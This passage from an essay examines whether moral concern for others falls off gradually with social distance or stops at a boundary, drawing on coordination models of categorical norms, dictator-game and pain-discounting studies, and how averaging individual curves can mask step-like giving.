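Now suppose the town's rule is to refuse anyone whose foreign accent is stronger than 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each shopkeeper's impression can be off by up to 5 points in either direction. One shopkeeper hears a customer's accent as exactly 60. The other is as likely to have heard less than 60 as more, so the chance that he will refuse is one half. The first shopkeeper will refuse only if that chance is at least 2/3, so she serves the customer.

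To be confident enough, she has to hear an accent of about 61.8. The other shopkeeper is in the same position and can work this out, so the cutoff is now 61.8 for both. The same problem arises at 61.8, so the cutoff moves to 63.7, then to 65.5. Ignoring complications near the end of the scale, it passes 100 after 22 rounds, and nobody refuses anyone. If p were below one half, the cutoff would fall until they refused everyone. Better hearing only slows this down. With errors of up to 1 point, the cutoff still moves by 0.37 points a round.

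The shopkeepers can't save the rule by agreeing to think only in terms of "foreign" and "local", because someone who has heard a borderline accent still knows that it was borderline. In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues prove the general result that when the trait and the errors are evenly spread, no cutoff is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from) unless p is exactly one half. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and a few people experimented at random. The cutoff drifted until everyone always punished or nobody ever did.

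A rule against anyone born outside the town is different. Suppose each shopkeeper gets a customer's birthplace wrong 5% of the time, and half of all customers are outsiders. A shopkeeper who thinks that a customer is an outsider can expect the other to agree if they are both right or both wrong:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

This is well above 2/3, so she refuses. When she thinks the customer is local, the chance that the other will refuse is only 0.095, so she serves. No customer leaves her estimate near 50%, and the rule holds.

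The answer depends on how common the trait is. If a share q of customers are outsiders and the error rate is ε, the chance that the other shopkeeper agrees with an "outsider" judgment is

1 − ε(1 − ε) / (q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε)

| Share of outsiders (q) | Error rate (ε) | Chance the other agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | 0.905 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.79 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.91 |

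So a yes-or-no trait isn't always enough. When one customer in twenty is an outsider and the error rate is 5%, half the apparent outsiders are locals, and the shopkeepers are no better off than they were at the cutoff. To coordinate against a small minority, people need a marker they almost never misread. This may be one reason persecuting governments have forced minorities to wear badges, although badges also make people easier to find.

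### Where cutoffs survive

Some shared rules can depend on degree. If a trait has only a few grades, a cutoff between two of them may last. Hoffman and colleagues give an example with ten grades and errors of up to one grade, in which a cutoff can last when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. With twenty grades and errors of up to two, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. A society with a handful of ranks could therefore enforce different treatment for each, with several boundaries instead of one.

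Cutoffs also work when people know what others saw. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, students could agree to wear flip-flops only above 95 degrees because they can all read the same large public thermometer in Harvard Square. An agency that acts alone can also use a cutoff, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it sues polluters.

This is a problem for the segregation example. Police and courts helped enforce the seating rules, and officials could in principle have carried a skin-tone chart. The argument works better for exclusion that depends on ordinary people, such as shunning, boycotts and refusals to hire.

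A more basic objection is that categories are easier to notice, remember and describe. Hoffman and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation but doubt it is all of it, because governments keep to categorical rules even when the stakes are high and they have plenty of time to think. For example, Barack Obama considered war over the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons after doing little about roughly 100,000 civilian deaths by other means.

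People may also like sharp rules because they are harder to cheat. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models a community in which some people have a good reason for not helping and others pretend to. Let γ be what a person ordinarily gives up by helping, b the value of being trusted next time, and ε the chance that a false excuse works. If the community accepts plausible excuses, people without a good reason will help only if the weight they put on the future is at least γ/((1 − ε)b). If it accepts no excuses, the minimum is γ/b. With γ = 0.5, b = 2 and ε = 0.4, the minimum falls from 0.42 to 0.25, so some people who would have made up an excuse help instead.

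Lie-Panis and colleagues predict rigid rules among strangers and flexible ones within families. Their model can explain why a duty to help might have no exceptions, but not who benefits from the duty and who doesn't. The coordination argument is still the better candidate for explaining that.

### Executions, an island and a pair of dice

Yoeli and colleagues tested whether people's judgments fit the pattern the coordination argument predicts. In the first study, 501 people read short stories about wrongdoing. One described a government that had executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, and another described a country that had attacked an island with between 1,000 and 10,000 inhabitants. Other participants read versions without the offence. The table compares how much people's answers changed from no offence to the smallest offence with the average change for each further step.

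| Question | Jump at the smallest offence | Change per further step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How morally wrong was the response to the protests? | 1.38 | 0.00 |
| Should allied countries denounce it? | 1.48 | 0.01 |
| How wrong was the attack on the island? | 1.42 | 0.00 |
| Should the island's owner defend it? | 1.06 | 0.04 |

Participants judged ten executions no more wrong than one. They also said they would be much more willing to support an ally who denounced the executions than one who did nothing, and the number of dead made no detectable difference here either. The exception is the question about defending the island, where the nine further steps add up to 0.36, about a third of the initial jump.

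These results come from participants who each saw only one version of each story. Somebody who reads that a government has executed seven protest leaders has nothing to compare it with, and may give the same answer as somebody who reads about three, simply because both sound terrible. If participants had seen both numbers, many would surely have said seven was worse.

The second study had 578 participants and used real money. A player chose between a fair die and one that favoured him, and the unfair die could cost his partner either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to punish him for what he had done to somebody else. Others played the partner and could pay to leave the game. The size of the possible loss had a larger effect on what people paid to leave than on what they paid to punish (p = 0.025), whereas unfairness affected both. Yoeli and colleagues take this as evidence that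 people punish according to categories even though they understand amounts.

A simpler reading is that the participants who could escape were protecting their own money, since people care whether they stand to lose 25 cents or 50. The punishers also had nobody to coordinate with, so the coordination argument applies to them only if they brought habits from ordinary life into the experiment. Both studies were about wrongful acts, and neither tested whether people exclude others by category.

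*Increased complexity of social category markers leads to diverse rule-based categorizations* comes closer to that. In this experiment, 784 people played an online game in which they competed for stars and could "zap" other players out of their way. The other players were marked by one of two colours, by a combination of shape and colour, or by a shade on a continuous gradient. With the more complex markers, participants grouped the players by a variety of simple rules and showed less bias between groups. This fits both arguments for a boundary, since people still drew lines when the markers were complicated, but there was less exclusion when they didn't all draw the same one.

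### Norms about how much to give

Groups also have norms about amounts, such as how much to give a beggar or how far to go out of one's way for a foreigner. Earlier models assumed that a norm has a few distinct versions, and suggested that almost any version could last once it was common, because people who deviate get into trouble. *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms* (Yan, Mathew and Boyd, 2023) shows that this reasoning fails when the norm can vary continuously.

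Suppose, for example, that people lose x² in satisfaction from others' disapproval when they give x dollars more or less than the average, and gain 0.1 from each extra dollar they give. Each person then does best by giving 5 cents more than the average. Once everyone does, the average rises by 5 cents, and everyone does best by adding another 5 cents. Small departures draw almost no disapproval, so even a weak preference can move the norm a long way.

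The shopkeepers had to judge a continuous trait in a person, whereas here the behaviour varies continuously, but the consequence for exclusion is similar. A community can't use social pressure alone to keep its generosity to outsiders at some arbitrary low level, because the level will drift towards what people privately prefer. A flat ban on helping outsiders can last if people punish a little help about as harshly as a lot, and the answers about the executions suggest that they might.

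Real norms are often less clear-cut. *The dynamics of costly social norms* (Jindani and Young, 2023) points out that costly norms such as duelling and footbinding are rarely all-or-nothing and usually exist in many forms. In four studies, *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle) found that people consistently distinguish grades of prohibition, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" weaker than "forbidden". A group might therefore have a sharp rule about who is an outsider, yet forbid marrying outsiders and only frown on eating with them.

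It is also possible that social pressure isn't why people follow these norms. In ASU News' *New research* (2025), anthropologist Sarah Mathew says that the dominant theories assume people follow norms for fear of what others will think or do. She and fellow anthropologists Yan and Boyd studied how Derung farmers divide the harvest from land they farm together. In *A norm about harvest division* (2025), they conclude that the farmers keep to their rule because they want to follow tradition.

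If people keep to rules of exclusion for the same reason, fear of acting alone can't be keeping those rules sharp today, though it might explain why sharp rules lasted long enough to become traditions. Coordination may still matter in a milder way, since the Derung study suggests that an established rule can save farmers from negotiating each time. A clear rule does this better than a vague one.

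### Children's sense of obligation

If groups teach their members where the boundary is, young children should draw it differently from adults. Marshall and colleagues review research suggesting such a difference, focusing on children aged 5 to 10. They define moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect someone.

In one study, children heard stories about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and said whether a bystander (the child's parent, a friend or a stranger) had to help. The youngest children generally said that all three had to. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help too, and in Uganda, older children were more likely than younger ones to say so. So children's sense of obligation doesn't automatically narrow as they grow up.

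The difference is larger for animals. American children aged 5 to 9 tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults saved one person even over 100 dogs. If a person's life has a welfare weight of 1, the children gave a dog's life a weight of at least 0.5 and the adults gave it less than 0.01. Adults may have a rule that humans come first, or they may give dogs a very small weight, and we can't tell which from a question that stops at 100 dogs. But felt closeness is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference, since adults are at least as fond of their dogs as children are.

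Marshall and colleagues suggest that children may learn narrower rules from the people around them, which would fit the argument about groups. Their other two suggestions don't require a boundary. Older children may better understand that helping means giving something up, or they may have a clearer idea of what friendship and distance involve.

The older children's reasons don't sound much like moral exclusion either. When American children judged whether a bystander had to help someone far away, the younger ones talked about how badly hurt or sad the person was. The older ones tended to say that people can choose what to do. They were denying that anybody had a duty to help, which is compatible with thinking the person matters a great deal. In other studies that Marshall and colleagues cite, older children gave more stickers to strangers than younger children did. So, at least in some places,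 children may become more generous to strangers at about the age when they stop thinking strangers are owed help.

### A sharp rule on top of gradual feelings

The stickers point to the main reply to the argument about groups. A sharp rule can govern what people do in public while their private concern for others falls off gradually. Suppose one of the shopkeepers gives an outsider's gain 0.2 times the weight of her own, and that getting caught serving an outsider would cost her $30 in lost business. She turns away an outsider who would gain $50 from being served, because 0.2 × $50 is only $10. She also turns away every other outsider with an ordinary request, so anyone watching the shop would conclude that outsiders don't count for her at all. But if an outsider needs medicine worth $500 to him, she will serve him, because 0.2 × $500 is $100, which is more than $30. If he comes to the back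 door at night and nobody will find out, she will serve him even if he would gain much less.

Hoffman and colleagues largely agree. They expect people to discriminate by degree when they act alone, and point out that individuals often treat others worse for being old, short, overweight or unattractive, although no society has built institutions around these traits as many have around race and sex. They also predict that results on tests of unconscious bias will follow categories less closely than public behaviour does, and that people's fear of a wrongdoer will vary with the harm he did even when their outrage doesn't. If their argument is right, it supports a boundary in the rules people enforce but gives no particular reason to expect one in people's welfare weights.

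The reply suggests a way to test the two arguments against each other. If the boundary exists only in the rules, people should treat outsiders noticeably better when nobody is watching. If they believe that outsiders have a subhuman essence, privacy should make much less difference.

Even this test could mislead, because rules can change feelings. Hoffman and colleagues think that habits people acquire where sharp rules are necessary can spill over into their moral intuitions elsewhere. A shopkeeper who has turned outsiders away for thirty years, at first only because the other shopkeeper did, may come to feel that they deserve it and then turn them away at the back door too.

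## The two-part view: first whether someone counts, then how much

The shopkeeper followed a sharp rule in public and had gradual feelings in private. On the two-part view, concern itself has both features, and a formula can combine them:

w = g × f(N)

Here w is the welfare weight, N is social distance and f is a curve that falls as distance grows. The gate, g, is 1 for people who count and 0 for people who don't. It has to depend on something besides distance, such as group membership or what the person deserves. Otherwise the formula would just describe a curve that drops to zero beyond some distance.

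Suppose f is the hyperbola with k = 0.05 and a woman's colleague is at number 30, so his weight is 0.4. If she decides that people like him don't count, his weight drops to zero. If she then changes her mind, it should go straight back to 0.4, because f hasn't changed.

Closeness should also stop mattering among the people she excludes. Suppose two members of a group she despises are at number 5 and number 80, and their weights would be 0.8 and 0.2 without the prejudice. If prejudice cuts every weight by 95%, their weights fall to 0.04 and 0.01, so the closer one still gets four times as much. If prejudice excludes them entirely, both weights fall to zero.

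### The hurdle model

Economists use a statistical model with the same structure, the double-hurdle model, which dates from 1971. For example, some households buy no meat in a given week because they are vegetarian and wouldn't buy it at any price, while others eat meat but found it too expensive that week. Economists can use the model to estimate separately whether a household is a potential buyer and, if so, how much it buys. Garcia (2013), in *Implementation of a double-hurdle model*, recommends it when the decision to take part is separate from the decision about the amount.

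The same problem comes up in dictator games, where one participant (the dictator) gets a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Many dictators keep everything. An older model, the tobit, assumes that everyone has a desired gift, which can be negative, and that people with negative desired gifts give nothing because the rules don't let them take money. The double-hurdle model also allows for people who would not give in any circumstances.

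Let p be the share of participants who are potential givers, and suppose their desired gifts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of participants who give nothing is then

1 − p × Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(μ/σ) is the chance that a potential giver's desired gift is above zero. If μ is $2 and σ is $4, that chance is 0.69. With p = 1, 31% of people give nothing. With p = 0.8, 45% give nothing: 20% who never would, and 25% who might have but didn't.

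The researcher sees only the combined 45%. To divide it up, she fits a normal distribution to the gifts people did make, works out how many zeros it should produce, and attributes the rest to people who never give. If desired gifts don't follow a normal distribution, this method can indicate a group of never-givers when there is none.

Watching the same people repeatedly helps identify those who never give, since a single gift rules someone out. A person who gives half the time has only a one in a thousand chance of giving nothing in ten opportunities. But a person who gives one time in ten has a 35% chance of doing so, and people with very small welfare weights probably give rarely.

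*An Application of the Panel Hurdle Model to Experimental Data* applies the repeated version to a public goods game, in which participants choose how much to contribute to a common pot. In the model, each participant is either a free-rider or a potential contributor. Participants were more likely to be potential contributors when they played with "house money" from the experimenter instead of their own money. The chapter concludes that house money changes a person's type, not only their behaviour.

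That does look like a gate opening, but it opened because of where the money came from, and a theory of exclusion needs a gate that depends on who would benefit. The model also sorts givers, whereas the two-part view needs a separate gate for each pair of giver and recipient, so that a man can be devoted to his brother and indifferent to his neighbour. And if a windfall is enough to make someone contribute, it is odd to say he would never have contributed.

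### What a gift of nothing means

Dictators who keep everything may still count the recipient. In the standard game, each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar, so if a dollar is worth the same to both players, anyone who gives the recipient a welfare weight below 1 does best by keeping all the money. Giving nothing is therefore as compatible with a weight of 0.9 as with a weight of zero, and a theory of giving has to explain why so many dictators give anything.

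Part of the answer seems to be which options players are given. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, collected data from nearly 200 dictators, some of whom could also take money from the other player. Far fewer people gave when taking was possible. Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated an earlier meta-study of these games and confirmed its results with one important exception. The option to take had no significant effect in the original meta-study but substantially reduced giving in their replication.

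Being allowed to take money presumably doesn't make people care less about the other player. So if someone would give $2 in the ordinary game but nothing in the version with taking, the $2 wasn't an accurate measure of concern. Some people who give nothing in the ordinary game would probably take money if they could, as the tobit model assumes.

Chlaß and Moffatt (2017), in *Giving in dictator games*, argue that under strict anonymity dictators give because they care how the right to decide is distributed, not how the money is. A dictator may share, on this view, because it seems unfair that only one player has a say. Chlaß and Moffatt say this explains why dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient, and why generous dictators prefer to avoid the game. If they are right, a dictator could give half the money to someone whose welfare he does not care about.

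### Taking pain for other people

*Social discounting of pain* gets closer to measuring welfare weights because its participants compared unequal harms. The researchers asked 67 people online to imagine a treatment against dementia that required a painful injection into the bone marrow, given either to them or to somebody else. The pain would last half an hour, and its intensity varied from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale. Participants made 18 choices about each of five people at different social distances. The participant's pain was worse than the other person's as often as it was milder, so someone who cared equally about both would give the pain to the other person half the time.

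| Social distance | Choices that gave the pain to the other person | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 33–47% |
| 5 | 50% | 44–56% |
| 45 | 57% | 50–64% |

Participants accepted more pain to spare the person closest to them. At distance 5 they were indifferent, and by distance 45 they slightly favoured themselves.

Someone who gave number 45 no weight at all would give that person the pain every time, for a score of 100%. A perfectly consistent person with a weight of 0.31, which the money curve with k = 0.05 predicts at that distance, would score 89%. The actual average of 57% is about what a consistent person with a weight between 0.71 and 1 would score. The true weight may well be lower, because careless answers pull scores towards 50% and nobody felt any pain, but the average is still far from the 100% that exclusion would produce.

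Like the money tasks, this one was too coarse to prove exclusion. Its most unequal choice was between a pain of 1 for the participant and a pain of 5 for the other person, so even a score of 100% would be consistent with giving the other person's pain any weight below 0.2.

The ordinary hyperbola can't produce weights above 1, which is why the researchers' model includes the altruism factor, θ:

w = θ / (1 + kN)

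With θ above 1, people close to the chooser can matter more to the chooser than the chooser's own self. This model fitted much better than the same curve with θ fixed at 1. Rachlin and Jones's estimates of V in the money experiments also correspond to a θ above 1, between 1.07 and 1.2.

There is also some evidence that θ and k respond to different things. *Social discounting of pain* cites one experiment in which testosterone made men discount distant people more steeply but didn't affect their generosity to close ones. In another, psychological stress raised the numerator of the curve but didn't change the discount rate.

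So there may well be two processes, as the two-part view holds, but neither is a gate. The model requires θ to be above zero, and θ multiplies the weights of everyone on the list, so halving it would halve a man's concern for both his brother and the neighbour he despises. Reducing only one would require a different θ for each recipient, and excluding some recipients would require setting their θ to zero, which would make θ equivalent to g.

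Unlike a gate, the curve also limits how far the weight can fall between number 1 and number 100. Whatever the values of θ and k, the weight on number 100 is more than a hundredth of the weight on number 1, because (1 + k)/(1 + 100k) is always above 1/100. If someone values their closest friend as much as themselves, their weight on number 100 must be above 0.01, so the model predicts they will pay 50 cents for that person to get $75 (0.01 × $75 = $0.75). If they refuse, this model is wrong about them, though a curve that falls faster than a hyperbola might still be right.

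Some participants showed a step, putting their closest person ahead of themselves and treating everyone else roughly as equals. The model fitted this pattern less well. But the step was from special treatment to equal treatment, which still left concern for others far above zero.

### Raising the benefit

A closed gate means a weight of zero, so researchers can again test for one by raising the benefit while keeping the cost small. Someone with a weight of 0.02 will pay $1 for another person to get $75, because that benefit is worth $1.50 to them (0.02 × $75), but someone whose gate is closed won't pay $1 however large the benefit is. The table shows what the benefit is worth to three choosers, who must each pay $1 to provide it.

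| Benefit to the other person | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.0002 | Gate closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | $0.50 | $0.005 | $0 |
| $75 | $1.50 | $0.015 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $20 | $0.20 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $200 | $2 | $0 |

The first chooser starts giving when the benefit passes $50 and the second when it passes $5,000, so an experiment with benefits only up to $1,000 would not show the second chooser giving.

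An experimenter could save money by lowering the cost instead. With a cost of one cent and a benefit of $75, the experiment would detect any weight above about 0.00013. But people will give up a cent for many reasons, including wanting to look nice, so they might give even if the recipient doesn't count to them at all. If the experimenter raises the benefit, each extra dollar is worth less than the last, a problem that questions about saving more lives avoid.

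Real people also make mistakes, so a single gift or refusal doesn't settle much. A common assumption, which the pain study also made, is that the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its value. For a $1 cost and a benefit of B dollars, one version is

P(give) = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − wB))

With a weight of 0.02, the chance of giving is 38% when the benefit is $25, 62% when it is $75 and 95% when it is $200. With a closed gate it is 27% every time. A person with a closed gate may therefore give quite often, and what identifies him is that he doesn't give more often as the benefit grows. (If he gives less often as it grows, his weight is negative.)

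People can ignore the size of a benefit for other reasons. They may not believe that the experimenter will hand over $10,000, or they may not be paying attention to the numbers, as may have happened with the stories about executed protesters. So the experimenter should also give the same participant the same choices about somebody the participant clearly cares about, such as a cousin. If the participant responds to the numbers for the cousin but not for a member of the despised group, inattention isn't the explanation.

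### Can a gate explain anything?

A sceptic will say that a gate can be added to fit almost any data. If a man gives his neighbour nothing one week and helps him the next, one can simply claim that his gate was closed and then opened. The gradual model is the special case in which every gate is open, so adding gates can never make the fit worse.

Statisticians deal with this by penalizing extra parameters. One standard score, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for each parameter equal to the natural logarithm of the number of observations. The pain study had 6,030 choices (67 people making 90 each), so the penalty is 8.7 points per parameter. Giving each participant a separate gate for each of the five recipients would add 335 parameters and a penalty of about 2,900 points. The study's best model was only 2,296 points better than one in which everybody's pain counts equally.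 Separate gates would therefore be very hard to justify with data like these, but a single rule that set the gate for everyone would add almost no penalty.

The rule for who counts has to be measured separately from the giving it is supposed to explain. A researcher could ask participants a month before the giving task whether fairness applies to various people they know, which is one of the attitudes in Opotow's account of moral inclusion. The two-part view predicts that the size of the benefit won't affect giving to the people they ruled out but will affect giving to others who feel equally close. If it affects giving to both groups, either the view is wrong or the question doesn't measure who counts.

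A defender of the two-part view could still say that a very large benefit makes people notice someone they had been ignoring and start to count them. That would explain why a man who refused to pay $1 for a stranger to get $75 agrees when the benefit is $10,000. Offering him the $75 choice again would test this explanation. If he gave the stranger a weight of 0.0002 all along, he should refuse again. If he has started to count the stranger, he should now give them the ordinary weight for someone at number 100, about 0.17, and be willing to pay $1 for any benefit above about $6.

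## Whether the smooth curve holds for individuals or only for averages

The gradual view and the two-part view both assume that a person's concern falls smoothly with social distance, at least among the people who count. Most of the evidence for this comes from curves fitted to whole groups. But a group's curve can fall smoothly even if every member gives generously up to some point on the list and then stops.

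### How averages turn steps into a slope

Suppose ten people will each give up $75 for anyone within a personal cutoff and nothing for anyone beyond it. Their cutoffs differ, so eight of them give to the fifth-closest person in their lives, five to the 20th and two to the 80th. The average amount given up then falls gradually, from $60 to $37.50 to $15, even though each person stops giving abruptly at a cutoff.

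| Social distance | People still giving | Average given up | Hyperbola with k = 0.05 | Median given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | $60.00 | $60.00 | $75.00 |
| 20 | 5 of 10 | $37.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| 80 | 2 of 10 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $0 |

A group's averages can match the hyperbola exactly even if each person's concern stops at a cutoff. The curve then describes only how many people have cutoffs beyond a given distance. Since cutoffs could follow any distribution, averaging individual steps can produce any falling curve, so a good fit to averages is no evidence against the boundary view.

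Unlike the mean, the median of these ten people (the middle answer when the answers are in order) stays at $75 until half of them have stopped giving. At number 20, where the group is evenly split, it is halfway between $75 and zero, and after that it is zero. Jones and Rachlin fitted their hyperbola to medians, so their participants can't have been all-or-nothing givers like these. If the median for number 80 is about $15, at least half the participants would give up about $15 or more for that person, so on the boundary view, most people's boundary would have to lie beyond number 80.

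Sharp drops that stop short of zero are still possible. In this invented group, each person has two levels of generosity and drops once from the higher to the lower:

| Person | Number 5 | Number 20 | Number 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $75 | $75 | $15 |
| B | $75 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| C | $60 | $60 | $15 |
| D | $50 | $5 | $5 |
| E | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Median | $60 | $37.50 | $15 |

The medians again fall exactly on the hyperbola. So Jones and Rachlin's result is good evidence that most people give something to distant acquaintances, but weak evidence that any one person's giving declines gradually.

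### Averages that describe nobody

Real groups vary enough for this to matter. In *What Makes You Generous?*, Ma, Pei and Jin (2015) gave 98 students at Zhejiang University the same choices that Jin and colleagues used, between 130 yuan each for the student and another person and a larger sum for the student alone. Hyperbolas fitted the group averages almost perfectly (r² = 0.99), with k = 0.074 for students who grew up in cities and 0.044 for those from the countryside. But when each student's choices were fitted separately, the average k was about two and a half times as high, at 0.189 for city students and 0.110 for rural ones. Jin and colleagues found a similar gap when payoffs were certain, with k = 0.044 for the group curve and 0.105 for the average student. A few students who discount very steeply can raise the average k a lot, but once their gifts are close to zero, even steeper discounting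 barely lowers the average gift.

The students also differed widely at the same distance. City students gave up an average of 61 yuan for person number 20, with a standard deviation of 51. If each of them had given up either 130 yuan or nothing, the standard deviation would have been 65, so some students must have chosen amounts in between. But the average is a poor guide to how much any particular student gave up.

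Averaging can also change which curve fits best. Ishii and Eisen (2018), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting*, compared how well four curves fit the hypothetical choices of 101 German and 119 Japanese students. The students chose between a gain for themselves and a gain of 60 euros or 7,500 yen for someone else, then made similar choices about who should lose money. The table gives each curve's Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for adjustable parameters. A lower AIC is better.

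| | Hyperbola with exponent | q-exponential | Hyperbola | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains, Germans | −45.92 | −34.64 | −12.89 | −4.20 |
| Gains, Japanese | −26.62 | −19.00 | −5.13 | 0.32 |
| Losses, Germans | −25.95 | −37.58 | −14.50 | −4.69 |
| Losses, Japanese | −43.26 | −28.27 | −13.42 | −5.21 |

On the exponential curve, generosity falls by the same percentage at every place on the list. The q-exponential is a family of curves that includes both the exponential and the ordinary hyperbola. The winner in three of the four rows adds an exponent, s, to social distance:

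v = V / (1 + kNˢ)

When s = 1, the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. When s is below 1, generosity falls faster at first and then flattens out more. Ishii and Eisen's estimates of s ranged from 0.48 to 0.71.

These curves were fitted to group averages, though, and averaging alone can push s below 1. Suppose two people follow ordinary hyperbolas exactly, one with k = 0.01 and the other with k = 0.5. Their average weights at social distances 5, 20 and 100 are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.26. No single hyperbola starting from a weight of 1 passes through those points, since k would have to be 0.12 at distance 5 and 0.03 at distance 100. A curve with s of about 0.5, close to the value Ishii and Eisen found for Japanese gains, nearly fits all three. A group can therefore have an s of about 0.5 even if every member has an s of 1.

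Stegall, Collette and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, fitted the same four curves separately to each of 40 students in Texas. For gains, the hyperbola with an exponent fit best for 14 students, the q-exponential for 10, the ordinary hyperbola for 9 and the exponential for 7. For losses, the ordinary hyperbola fit best for the most students, 13. Each student gave only seven amounts for gains and seven for losses, so small inconsistencies could easily change which curve fit best. Still, these results give no reason to think that everyone follows the curve that fits the group.

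### A curve that can be a slope or a step

To find out whether individuals have steps, it helps to use a curve that can take either shape. The constant-sensitivity curve is one:

v = exp(−(aN)ᵇ)

Here v is the share of the full amount that a person gives, a sets where the decline happens, and b sets how step-like it is. This b is unrelated to the b for the value of being trusted in the earlier model of rigid rules. Ebert and Prelec introduced the curve in 2007 for delayed rewards. The table gives v for a = 0.05.

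| Social distance | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With b = 8, the person gives almost everything to number 10 and almost nothing to number 40. Whatever b is, the curve passes through 0.37 at a distance of 1/a, which is 20 here. With a larger b, more of the fall happens close to that point.

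Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, fitted this curve to the choices of 51 students in Guangzhou and 51 in Lyon. Each student named real people at distances 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, then made 40 decisions about how to split a sum of 80 to 120 yuan or euros with someone, and could give any amount. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid out a tenth of it, and the students transferred the other person's share under supervision. Distances 50 and 100 stood for strangers, and the students knew that any money for them would go to charity.

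| Social distance | Average share given, Chinese (SD) | Average share given, French (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.84 (0.20) | 0.67 (0.22) |
| 2 | 0.70 (0.23) | 0.57 (0.24) |
| 3 | 0.66 (0.26) | 0.56 (0.25) |
| 5 | 0.56 (0.27) | 0.47 (0.20) |
| 10 | 0.43 (0.24) | 0.43 (0.21) |
| 20 | 0.36 (0.22) | 0.36 (0.19) |
| 50 | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.15) |
| 100 | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.08 (0.15) |

The Chinese students gave 17% to number 50 and 7% to number 100, even though charity got the money both times. They seem to have responded to the position on the scale as well as to where the money would go.

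Liu and colleagues compared the constant-sensitivity curve with the hyperbola and with a "beta-delta" curve, v = βδᴺ, which starts at β and falls by the same percentage at each place. All three curves have two adjustable parameters. The table gives the average AIC over the students in each group.

| Curve | Chinese | French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant sensitivity | −64.95 | −65.48 |
| Beta-delta | −59.79 | −67.53 |
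| Hyperbola | −61.28 | −65.28 |

The differences in fit between the curves are large when summed over a whole group. The constant-sensitivity curve fits better than the hyperbola by 145 points among the Chinese students, and the beta-delta curve fits better than the constant-sensitivity curve by 105 among the French. For the average student, however, the best curve leads the next by only 2 to 4 points, and by a common rule of thumb only a gap above 10 is strong evidence. It is also unclear from the averages how many students each curve fitted best.

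The average b was 0.93 for the Chinese students and 0.53 for the French, so the typical decline was gradual in both groups. But b varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.81 and 0.43. Liu and colleagues write that b appears to be above 1 for nearly half the Chinese students, who would then give about equally to the few people closest to them before their giving dropped. This is only weak evidence of a step, because even a Chinese student one standard deviation above the average would have a b of about 1.75. With a = 0.05, this student would give 74% to number 10 and 3% to number 40, which is a steeper decline than the 61% and 14% for b = 1 but still far from all or nothing.

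The averages and standard deviations also limit how high any student's b could have been. In groups this size, the maximum is about 6.6 for a Chinese student and 3.5 for a French one, and a student could reach it only if everyone else in the group had identical b values. The limit doesn't cover one Chinese student, for whom the fit failed. So perfect steps from giving everything to giving nothing must have been rare or absent.

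The constant-sensitivity curve can hide a step when giving starts at a lower level, because the curve always starts at 1, which here means giving away the whole sum. A student who gives half to everyone up to number 20, and 5% to numbers 50 and 100, has an obvious step. But to reach 0.5 by number 1, the curve has to fall very steeply at first and slowly after that, which requires a low b. A curve through his gifts to numbers 1 and 50 has a b of about 0.37, so his giving would look less step-like than the average French student's.

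This may be why b was lower in France, where students gave less to person number 1. The other two curves can start below 1, and for the French students they started on average at 0.67 (beta-delta) and 0.77 (hyperbola). The difference in b between the two countries may therefore reflect how much students gave to the people closest to them, and not how suddenly they stopped giving.

The standard deviations provide a check that doesn't depend on any curve. At number 20, both groups gave an average of 36%. If 72% of the students had given half and the rest nothing, the standard deviation would have been 0.22, and the actual figures were 0.22 and 0.19. So the students could have been splitting evenly or refusing, although many other patterns would have produced the same spread. At number 50, the same assumption predicts 0.24 for the Chinese students and 0.21 for the French. The actual figures,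 0.13 and 0.15, are much lower, so there must have been some small gifts. (A student's score is an average over five decisions, so some of these small gifts could be one even split among several refusals.)

### Relatives near the top of the list

The Chinese students were more generous only toward family. Liu and colleagues counted partners as family and found no significant difference between the countries in giving to anyone else. Students in both countries gave more to relatives than to other people at the same social distance. Averaged over distances 1 to 20, the difference was about 12% of the sum. This kinship premium shrank with distance in both groups and was larger among the Chinese students, especially for their closest relatives.

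Liu and colleagues had also expected the Chinese students to give more to distant people than the French students did, because China is supposed to be a more collectivist society. The Chinese students did score higher on a questionnaire about social obligation, but their gifts to numbers 10 and beyond were not significantly larger. The researchers point out that agreeing with a questionnaire statement, unlike giving, cost the students no money.

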